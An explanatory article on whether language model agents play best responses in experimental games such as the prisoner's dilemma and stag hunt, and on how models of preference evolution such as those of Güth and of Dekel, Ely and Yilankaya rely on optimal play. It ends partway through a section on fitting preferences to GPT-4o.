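# Do language model agents play best responses? Evidence from games, and what it means for models of preference evolution

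## Best responses, equilibrium and how a language model plays a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the best response, the action with the highest expected utility for a player given a belief about what the other players will do. In the past few years, researchers have had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the games that economists have long run with human subjects, to see whether a model picks what is best for it given what the other player does.

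Whether language model agents play best responses matters for theories of how preferences evolve. In models of indirect evolution, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. These models assume that players act optimally on whatever preferences they have. If agents with a taste for fairness instead lost points because they misjudged their opponents, selection would remove the taste for fairness even though the misjudgement caused the losses.

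### The prisoner's dilemma and two other games

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan of play. In a one-round game, it is a single action or a random mix of actions (a mixed strategy). In a ten-round game, it specifies a move for every possible history of play.

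In the prisoner's dilemma two players each cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The standard payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The points are material payoffs, which determine a player's success under selection. Utility instead measures how well an outcome serves the player's own goals, or subjective preferences. The two are the same for a player that cares only about its own points. A player that values both players' points equally gets a utility of 6 from mutual cooperation, 5 when exactly one player defects, and 2 from mutual defection, so cooperation is its better action whatever the other player does.

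The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that theorists who follow Paul Samuelson's work of 1938 define utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. Many economists use this definition, but it makes "agents maximise utility" a tautology, and a model that cooperates simply counts as having cooperative preferences. A test of best response therefore needs a utility fixed in advance, and experimenters usually use the points in the payoff table.

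With that utility, a player who believes the other will cooperate with probability *p* expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p* whatever the value of *p*, so it strictly dominates cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

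A coordination game rewards players for matching each other. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go for the stag together get 2 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to go for the stag, and another for both to go for a hare. Going for the stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

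In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. For a responder who dislikes unfair splits strongly enough, rejecting a low offer is a best response.

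Players need to know more in some of these games than in others. To avoid a dominated action, a player needs to know only its own payoffs. For an equilibrium without random mixing, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much stronger sufficient condition, which it calls implausibly strong: the players are rational and know what the others will choose. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma about a model's ability to predict its opponent, which it needs to choose well in a stag hunt.

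### Three standards of rational play

People who say a model "plays rationally" conflate three standards: a best response to the player's own belief about what the opponent will do, a best response to what the opponent actually does, and equilibrium play.

A hunter who thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner will go for a hare expects 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points from the stag and 1 from the hare, so the hare is the best response to that belief. If the partner in fact goes for the stag, the hunter misses out on a point because the prediction was wrong, even though the reasoning was sound.

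Suppose a second hunter has the same belief and the same partner, but picks the stag because it came first on the list of options. The hunter earns 2, the most the game offers. The choice is a best response to what the partner did, but not to what the hunter believed the partner would do. An experimenter who looked only at scores would rank this hunter above the first, who acted on its belief.

Equilibrium play can also earn less than a best response against a real opponent. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matching player wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Against an opponent who plays heads 80% of the time, the equilibrium mix earns the matching player 0 on average, while always playing heads earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Always playing heads is the best response, but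 it is not part of an equilibrium, because the opponent could exploit it by switching to tails.

Equilibrium is also a property of a set of strategies, so one player's move is seldom enough to show whether play is in equilibrium. If one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, each move is part of some equilibrium, but the two together do not form one. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Game Theory*, says equilibrium requires that each action be optimal given the player's beliefs and that those beliefs be correct. If play is out of equilibrium, then at least one player chose badly given their beliefs or had mistaken beliefs.

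Researchers can measure these two failures separately by asking a model for its belief. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a judge extracts the model's stated prediction, a program computes the payoff of every possible action against it, and the model passes if its action is among the best. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) separately scores how far the stated belief is from the belief that equilibrium implies, and whether the action is a best response to the stated belief.

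A player's action frequencies can match an equilibrium even when the player is not playing best responses. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) measures how far the action frequencies over 50 rounds were from the nearest equilibrium, with 0 for a perfect match. In some matching-pennies games, both models alternated between the two sides, so each side came up half the time and the distance was 0.00. Yet one player won every round, and its opponent never adapted despite having the correct payoffs in its prompt.

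### What repetition changes

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and both know the number of rounds. In round ten, their choices cannot affect any later round, so both defect. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, makes defection in every round the equilibrium outcome.

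Constant defection is not the best response to every opponent. Against grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects in every later round, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. A model that cooperates early may therefore be making a mistake, or it may have correctly predicted how its opponent would play.

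Backward induction cannot start without a known last round. Let δ be the probability that another round follows. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), while defecting at once is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. The folk theorem generalises this result. If players care enough about the future, any pattern of play that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on it can occur in equilibrium. High rates of cooperation and high rates of defection are therefore both compatible with equilibrium play in such games, and an experimenter learns more by checking a player's responses to a particular opponent than by measuring those rates.

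### The anatomy of a game prompt

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it a player, researchers wrap it in a program that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state of the game. Many later experiments follow the pattern set by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. Their program described the payoff table in sentences, listed the moves and scores of all earlier rounds, and asked for the next move. It sent a matching prompt to the other player, added both answers to the history, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds.

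*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models on 38 games, using prompts with the same three parts: rules, history and question. Its example of a prisoner's dilemma has the standard payoffs. If both players choose option J, each gets 3 points, and if both choose option F, each gets 1. If only one chooses F, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt also gives the total number of rounds, so backward induction applies.

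Akata and colleagues named the options F and J to keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" out of the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos later showed that those words can strongly affect play. With the standard payoffs and the labels Cooperate and Defect, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B (open models from 2024) cooperated in every round when they answered without written reasoning. With Circle and Square as labels and the game otherwise disguised, their cooperation fell to 52%, 36% and 47%. The payoffs were the same, so the 100% cooperation cannot have come from weighing them. Even with neutral labels, models usually failed to play close to an equilibrium. In 48 random games with such labels, the best of the four models tested came close in 42% of games and the worst in none.

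*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B consistently favoured particular letters as action labels, which explained part of their poor play. To guard against this bias, Affonso drew the labels at random from six letter pairs and shuffled the order of the options. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always labelled the options A and B, in that order, and lists this as an unresolved question about its results.

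In a coordination game, two copies of a model that both pick the first option on the list will always match, even if neither considers what the other will do. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models coordinated in 85% of scenarios when the order of options was fixed, and that this rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the order was random. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

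**Story and numbers.** The same researchers compared prisoner's dilemmas told as realistic stories, such as an arms race, with the bare payoffs. In the stories, models chose mutual cooperation 47% of the time. With payoffs alone, they chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91% of the time. A story adds considerations that the payoffs omit, so cooperating in it may be a sensible response to a different utility. But rewording does not always matter. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot, as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed heavily and o1-mini still tended to free-ride, although the reworded version ran only once.

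Multiplying every payoff by ten changes no best response, so the size of the numbers should not affect play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five commercial models and multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation rates changed in all five, ranging from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20. This is stronger evidence of non-strategic play than the effect of stories, because standard theory predicts no change if the stated payoffs fully describe the model's preferences.

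**Goals and personas.** Sobotka and colleagues told the models in the prompt that all players want to maximise their points. This defines each player's utility as its points, so cooperation in a one-round dilemma counts as an error. Without that statement, cooperation could reflect a preference. Even explicit instructions can have the opposite of their intended effect. In experiments by Han and colleagues, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative.

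A model in these experiments learns about its opponent only from the record of play in the prompt, but that record can also influence its choice directly. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave Llama-3-8B neutral labels and an invented history in which one action kept recurring, the model assigned that action a probability of 85% to 93%. A model that repeats past actions in this way can look like a committed cooperator or defector.

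**Temperature.** A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the temperature setting governs how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable option, and at 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. On 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts with the usual labels, Llama-3-8B gave defection an average probability of 61%, and defection was the more likely action on every prompt. The model would therefore always defect at temperature 0 but cooperate about four times in ten at 1. Akata and colleagues used 0 and Affonso used 1, so their cooperation rates do not measure quite the same thing.

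An agent can choose randomly even when it reasons about its opponent. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models an agent that draws one guess about the opponent from its current beliefs and best-responds to that guess. Such a hunter, if it thinks the other hunter is 60% likely to go for the stag, would go for the stag 60% of the time, while an expected-utility maximiser with the same belief would always do so. Telling noisy choice from unusual preferences is a separate problem.

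Some experiments let the model reason in writing before it answers, and others allow only the answer. Reasoning changes play, but not always towards equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a measure on which 2 means that both players cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual labels, Llama-3-70B's score in that game fell from 2.00 to 0.00 when it reasoned step by step. In matching pennies, reasoning moved the same model away from equilibrium, from 0.02 to 0.25.

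Asking a model to predict its opponent's move can change the move it then makes. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 coordinated better in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting points, when it first had to predict the other player's choice. *Instrumenting Failure* asks for the model's belief in a separate call after it has acted, so the stated belief cannot have shaped the choice. However, the model may state a belief it never used.

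## How models of preference evolution use optimal play

In the simplest evolutionary models, each individual inherits a strategy, plays it against whomever it meets, and leaves more descendants the more points it earns. In *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992), Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari instead let individuals inherit preferences and choose their own actions, so selection can change their behaviour only by changing their preferences. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach.

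### From preferences to payoffs and back

Each generation begins with a population whose members have different preferences. They meet at random in pairs and play a game, and each player best-responds to the other according to its own preferences. Each pair therefore plays a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the players' preferences, which need not be an equilibrium in material payoffs. Preference types that earn above-average material payoffs make up a larger share of the next generation, and the process repeats.

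Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, work through the cycle in a trust game. The first player can take a safe payoff, say 0.4 points, which leaves the second player with nothing, or trust the second player. A trusted second player can reward the first, so that the first gets 1 point and the second gets 0.6, or exploit the first, so that the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Some individuals have a conscience, which lowers their utility from exploiting by *m*. If *m* is more than 0.4, they prefer to reward. *m* affects their choice but is not subtracted from the points that determine reproduction.

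If first players can see who has a conscience, they trust only those people, who earn 0.6 as second players while everyone else earns 0. The conscience spreads, even though each person who has one passes up a chance to take 1. If first players can't see who has a conscience, they trust everyone as long as more than 40% of the population has one. Exploiters then earn 1 while people with a conscience earn 0.6, so the conscientious share shrinks until it reaches 40% and first players stop trusting anyone.

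Berninghaus and colleagues also let first players pay for an imperfect signal of the other player's type. An entirely trustworthy population still cannot last, because nobody in it would pay for the signal, so exploiters would go unnoticed.

Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the approach to retaliation. He showed that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can have more reproductive success than individuals without one, even though retaliation cannot undo the original harm.

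### The model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya

Many early models covered one game and a narrow range of preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) covers every symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions and lets mutants have any utility function over the outcomes.

In the material game, a player earns π(*a*, *a*′) points for playing *a* against *a*′. A preference type θ is a utility function that assigns a number, θ(*a*, *a*′), to the same pair of actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a type is four numbers, one for each cell of the payoff table, which can be unrelated to the points. The share of the population with type θ is μ(θ), and everyone knows these shares.

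Before playing, each player sees the opponent's type with probability *p*, the observability, and otherwise learns nothing about it. A type's behaviour therefore has two parts: *b*(θ, θ′), its action or random mix against an opponent it recognises as θ′, and *b*(θ, ∅), its action against an opponent it cannot identify. On average, type θ plays this mix against θ′:

*B*(θ, θ′) = *p* · *b*(θ, θ′) + (1 − *p*) · *b*(θ, ∅)

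Two best-reply conditions determine behaviour, and a third expression gives its result:

- Against a recognised opponent, *b*(θ, θ′) maximises θ(*a*, *B*(θ′, θ)) over all actions *a*.
- Against an unidentified opponent, *b*(θ, ∅) maximises the average of θ(*a*, *B*(θ′, θ)) over all types θ′, weighted by their shares μ(θ′).
- The average fitness of type θ is the average of π(*B*(θ, θ′), *B*(θ′, θ)) over all types θ′, with the same weights.

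Players maximise θ, but π determines how many descendants they have. The model links the two by assuming that both best-reply conditions hold exactly.

Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, summarise the conditions for stability in these models. All types already in the population (the residents) must earn the same average fitness. A small group of mutants, whatever their preferences, must neither earn more than the residents nor push the residents into very different behaviour. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the model to games between members of several populations and still assume that everyone plays a best response.

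### Why observability matters

If everyone can see everyone else's preferences (*p* = 1), a stable population must play efficiently. Here, a strategy *x* is efficient if each player earns at least as much when both use *x* as when both use any other strategy *y*: π(*x*, *x*) ≥ π(*y*, *y*) for every *y*.

Suppose the residents play *x* although both players would earn more from *y*, and a few mutants appear who are indifferent between all outcomes. Every action is a best response for the mutants, so there is an equilibrium in which they play *x* against residents and *y* among themselves. They do as well as residents when they meet residents, and better when they meet each other, so they spread. Arthur Robson described the same mechanism for inherited strategies in 1990 and called it the "secret handshake".

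A strategy can always be stable if it is efficient and is the only best reply to itself in points. If the residents prefer that strategy whatever the opponent does, a mutant who plays anything else against them earns less, and mutants cannot earn more with each other than residents do.

If preferences are hidden (*p* = 0), a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Residents cannot treat mutants differently, and while mutants are rare, residents have almost no reason to change what they do. If some action *y* earns more points against the residents' strategy *x* than *x* does, mutants who always prefer *y* will play it, earn more than the residents and spread. Only a strategy that is a best reply to itself in points is safe from such mutants, so residents end up behaving as if they cared only about points, whatever their preferences.

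In the stag hunt, a population of hare hunters is stable when preferences are hidden, because a mutant who hunts stags almost always does so alone and earns nothing. The population is no longer stable when preferences are visible, because mutants can then hunt hares with the residents and stags with each other.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that Dekel and colleagues' two requirements still hold for intermediate values of *p* near the extremes. Stable play must be efficient when *p* is close to 1, and it must be an equilibrium in points when *p* is close to 0. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) points out that there may be no stable outcome when preferences are partly visible, because efficiency and equilibrium can conflict.

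### Conditional cooperators against defectors

Efficiency and equilibrium conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is efficient but mutual defection is the only equilibrium in points. In the standard version, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a population has two types of player. Defectors care only about points. Conditional cooperators do too, except that they value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. If a conditional cooperator thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *q*, it expects a utility of 6*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting, the same as a defector would expect from defecting. It cooperates if *q* is at least 1/2.

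When players can see each other's types, two conditional cooperators can recognise each other, cooperate and earn 3 each. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, both defect and earn 1 each. If conditional cooperators make up a share *s* of the population, they earn 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s* on average, while defectors earn 1. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more than defectors whenever *s* is above zero, so their share grows even if it starts out small.

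When types are hidden, a conditional cooperator can base its choice only on *s*, the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If *s* is below 1/2, conditional cooperators defect, everyone earns 1, and selection favours neither type. If *s* is at least 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which conditional cooperators cooperate with everyone. They then average 3*s*, while defectors average 5*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 4*s*. Defectors therefore spread until conditional cooperators fall below half the population and stop cooperating, though their preference can survive.

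| | Conditional cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| **Types visible** | 1 + 2*s* | 1 |
| **Types hidden, conditional cooperators cooperate** | 3*s* | 1 + 4*s* |
| **Types hidden, everyone defects** | 1 | 1 |

Conditional cooperators can keep defectors out even when visibility is imperfect. Suppose nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator and cooperates with anyone they cannot identify. A rare defector, recognised with probability *p*, earns 1 when recognised and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4*p*. When *p* is above 1/2, this is less than the 3 that conditional cooperators earn with each other.

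However, conditional cooperators who recognise each other do better than defectors only if they coordinate on mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between them, because each prefers to defect when they expect the other to defect.

Some mutants are more dangerous than plain defectors. The resident conditional cooperators will cooperate even with a partner they know cooperates only 60% of the time. That partner averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points against them, more than the 3 they earn with each other. If the partner is a mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes, this is also an equilibrium. To be safe from every mutant, the residents must cooperate only with partners who are certain to cooperate, which requires them to be exactly indifferent between cooperating with a sure cooperator and exploiting it. If they strictly preferred to cooperate, they would still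 prefer it when the partner occasionally defected, and a mutant could profit from that.

### The commitment effect

Conditional cooperators succeed because of how they play with each other. A visible preference can also benefit its holder by changing how other types play. Economists call this the commitment effect. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about the strategic advantage of binding oneself to a course of action.

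Alger and Weibull illustrate how these models use optimal play with a hawk-dove game. Two hawks lose 1 point each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0. Players who care only about points play hawk two-thirds of the time against each other and average 2/3 of a point. A rare mutant who always prefers hawk, and whose opponents can see this, earns 4 in nearly every match because their best response is dove. The mutant's advantage comes entirely from these best responses. If its opponents ignored its preference and kept mixing as before, it would average 4 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, no more than they do.

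As hawks spread, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up 10/13 of the population. Both types then average only 2/13 of a point.

Small biases can help a player in the same way. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example in which two people fish in a shared lake. A player who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* earns (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*² points. Two selfish players, who care only about their own points, each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful player, who subtracts half the other's points from its own, chooses 4.52 against a selfish opponent. The opponent anticipates this and reduces its effort to 3.87, because heavier fishing by one person lowers the other's return. The spiteful player then earns 16.02, slightly more than selfish players earn with each other, so spite can enter the population.

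If the spite were hidden, selfish opponents would keep choosing 4. The spiteful player would then choose 4.5 and earn 15.75, and selection would remove the spite.

Heifetz and colleagues explain why such biases survive so widely. A small bias τ has a direct effect on a player's points, through the player's own action *x*, and an indirect effect, through the opponent's action *y*:

dπ/dτ = (∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/dτ) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/dτ)

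An unbiased player already chooses the *x* that earns the most points, so ∂π/∂*x* is zero and the shift in *x* from a tiny bias loses almost no points. The opponent did not choose *y* to suit the player, so the second term is usually not zero, and a small bias in the right direction raises the player's points. In almost every game of this kind, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of bias earns more than none, so selection does not eliminate it.

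The argument requires that players can see each other's preferences and that actions vary smoothly. Heifetz and colleagues also assume that each pair of types has exactly one equilibrium, since a bias might help in one equilibrium and hurt in another. Under some further conditions on payoffs, they show that any population that starts with every degree of bias converges to a single degree.

The game determines which bias spreads. Alger and Weibull report that Bester and Güth studied a game of the same form as the fishing example in 1998, with a parameter *c* in place of the −1/2. Later work extended their analysis to negative values of *c*. The stable type weights its own points by 1 − *c*/2 and the other player's by *c*/2. If one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile (*c* > 0), as when people hunt big game together, altruism spreads because an altruist's extra effort draws more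 effort from its partner. If one player's effort makes the other's less worthwhile (*c* < 0), spite spreads. In the fishing game, the stable type subtracts a fifth of the other player's points from its own.

### Homo moralis

When preferences are hidden and matching is random, only behaviour that maximises an individual's own points can last. Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that this changes if individuals tend to meet their own type, as relatives or neighbours do, even if they don't recognise it. They measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which for a rare mutant is the probability of meeting another mutant.

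The preference that selection then favours belongs to a class they call *homo moralis*. A player of this kind who chooses *x* against *y* gets a utility of

(1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*)

The first part is the player's own points. The second is what the player would earn if the other player did the same, which resembles Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act as one does. The weight κ on the second part is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the player is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 the player chooses whatever would be best if both players chose it.

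The stable degree of morality equals σ. A rare mutant who plays *y* in a population that plays *x* meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it averages (1 − σ)π(*y*, *x*) + σπ(*y*, *y*) points. A *homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises this same average, so residents of that type already play the strategy that would earn a mutant the most, and no mutant can do better by playing differently.

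For siblings, σ = 1/2, because a sibling of someone with a rare, genetically dominant trait has a one-half chance of sharing it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, when both players have κ = 1/2, each cooperates with probability 2/3 and averages about 2.56 points. A rare mutant who always cooperates averages 2.50, and one who always defects averages 2.33. With these payoffs, *homo moralis* always defects if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperates if κ is 2/3 or more.

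Wang and Wu let players choose their partners, so assortativity arises from their choices. Players who maximise the pair's total points can fail in this model, because they accept partners who take most of the total. When types are hidden, the players who do well are those who get utility only when matched with their own type, and who then maximise the pair's total. The model still relies on optimal play, because it requires every matched pair to play an equilibrium.

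### What the chain assumes

All of these results depend on four assumptions: preferences are stable, players choose optimally given their preferences, their beliefs are correct, and learning is much faster than selection.

If preferences are stable, a player's type is a single utility function that it keeps from match to match. Relabeling the options or rescaling the payoffs changed what several language models did. When this happens, a player's choices in one setting may not reveal a preference that selection could act on in another.

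Dekel and colleagues assume optimal choice in both of their best-reply conditions, through the word "maximises". Without that assumption, a type's points also depend on its mistakes, so they no longer measure how well its preferences serve it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that some results in this literature can fail if players don't have to play a Nash equilibrium.

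Correct beliefs matter even when preferences are visible. Knowing that an opponent prefers to play hawk helps only a player who infers that the opponent will play hawk. When preferences are hidden, players must know how common each type is and how each behaves. A conditional cooperator who thinks its own type makes up 60% of the population, when the true figure is 30%, may keep cooperating and lose points to defectors.

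The last assumption, which Dekel and colleagues state in a footnote, is that players learn to play an equilibrium much faster than selection changes the mix of preferences. The fishing game shows why the order matters. Suppose a selfish player does not know that its new opponent is spiteful and starts at an effort of 4. The spiteful player responds with 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish players earn against each other. Once the selfish player has adjusted to 3.875, the spiteful player earns about 16.03. Selection would therefore eliminate spite if it acted after the first round, but favour it if it acted after both players had adjusted.

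## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

When a language model cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating may be its best response because it cares about the other player's points, or it may care only about its own points and have made a mistake. Models of preference evolution assume that players always best-respond, which rules out such mistakes. An experimenter cannot tell from a single choice which explanation is right.

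### Altruism and noise in one payoff table

Let a player's utility be its own points plus *a* times the other player's. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + 3*a* and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5*a* and defecting gives 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 1/4.

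A player with *a* above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever it expects the other player to do, and a player with *a* below 1/4 always defects. A player with *a* between 1/4 and 2/3 wants to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, because cooperating with a defector loses it less (1 point instead of 2) and gains the other player more (4 points instead of 3).

Economists often model mistakes with a logit response, a rule of noisy choice in which better actions are more likely. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ*u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and λ is the precision. With two actions, this gives

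P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ*d*))

where *d* is the utility the player gives up by cooperating. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows it almost always picks the better action. A selfish player who thinks the other is 50% likely to cooperate gives up 1.5 points by cooperating, so it cooperates 50% of the time at λ = 0, 18% at λ = 1 and 1% at λ = 3.

More noise moves a selfish player's cooperation rate towards 50% but never past it. Logit noise around selfish preferences therefore cannot explain a one-shot cooperation rate above 50%, while either noise or altruism can explain a lower rate. For example, a selfish player with λ = 0.92 and an altruistic player with *a* = 0.3 and λ = 3.08 would both cooperate 20% of the time.

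To separate preferences from mistakes, an experimenter has to change how much a player loses by cooperating relative to how much the other player gains. If mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points instead of 3, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 4, whatever the other player does.

| | Standard payoffs | Mutual cooperation pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
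| **Selfish, λ = 0.92** | 20% | 28% |
| ***a* = 0.3, λ = 3.08** | 20% | 65% |

Multiplying every payoff by ten would not distinguish the two players, because it has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, and both would again cooperate equally often. A noisy player with stable preferences will therefore also respond to rescaling, so the sensitivity to scale that Han and colleagues found in five commercial models could come partly from noise.

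Beliefs are a third unknown, alongside *a* and λ. When *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, *a* and λ do not determine a player's choice, and a conditional cooperator may defect only because it expects the other player to defect. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends less on altruism itself than on what players believe about each other's altruism and how well that belief survives doubt.

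A language model's last computational step is a logit rule, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and the program picks each one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). If the scores were utilities, λ would be one divided by the temperature. But the mathematics doesn't require the scores to follow the payoffs in the prompt.

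That is also why the 50% rule excludes less than it seems to. It excludes errors that become rarer the more they reduce the player's payoff, but not a fixed habit, such as Llama-3-70B's tendency to choose the action labelled "Cooperate" in the experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos.

### Cooperating with a copy of oneself

The puzzle rarely arises in its plain form with recent models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples per decision. Eight, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. With the standard payoffs, a precise player with any *a* below 1/4 would always defect, so constant defection does not show that these models give no weight to the other player.

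The researchers then told the models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never above that.

These models were still self-interested. A judge model checked their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It found the pursuit of individual gain across all models and settings, but rarely found concern for total welfare. The argument that a similar player will make the same choice became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. If a score of 70% is taken as a 70% chance of matching choices, and the other player is assumed to defect otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points from cooperating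 and 1 from defecting.

Whether this is a mistake depends on one's decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defection still dominates. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for, so a selfish player can cooperate without making a mistake. The usual definition of a best response holds the belief about the other player fixed while comparing actions, which matches the causal view. A selfish player can therefore cooperate either by mistake or because of evidential reasoning, and an analyst who fits only *a* and λ will record the second kind of cooperation as altruism.

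### Fitting preferences to GPT-4o

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first released in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues varied the payoffs in the way that identification requires. They gave GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) the games that Van Leeuwen and Alger had run with 112 people: a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a small ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. The model played each of the 18 scenarios 50 times. It stated what it would do at every decision point and what it expected others to do, so the researchers did not have to guess its beliefs.

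In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first player and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, compared with 30% and 31% for the human subjects. It cooperated 2% of the time in reply to defection. Its cooperation as first player varied little with the payoffs, ranging from 94% to 100% across the six payoff tables, while the human subjects' ranged from 18% to 43%.

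Second players' choices are useful because they don't depend on a belief about the first player's move. In one table, if the first player cooperates, a second player who also cooperates gets 45 points, and so does the first. Defecting would give the second player 90 and the first 10. Cooperating therefore means giving up 45 points so that the other player gains 35, which is worthwhile only if *a* is at least about 1.3. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time. But when the first player defected in the same table, GPT-4o could have given the other player 75 extra points by giving up 5, which is worthwhile if *a* is above about 0.07, and it almost never did. No single value of *a* fits both choices.

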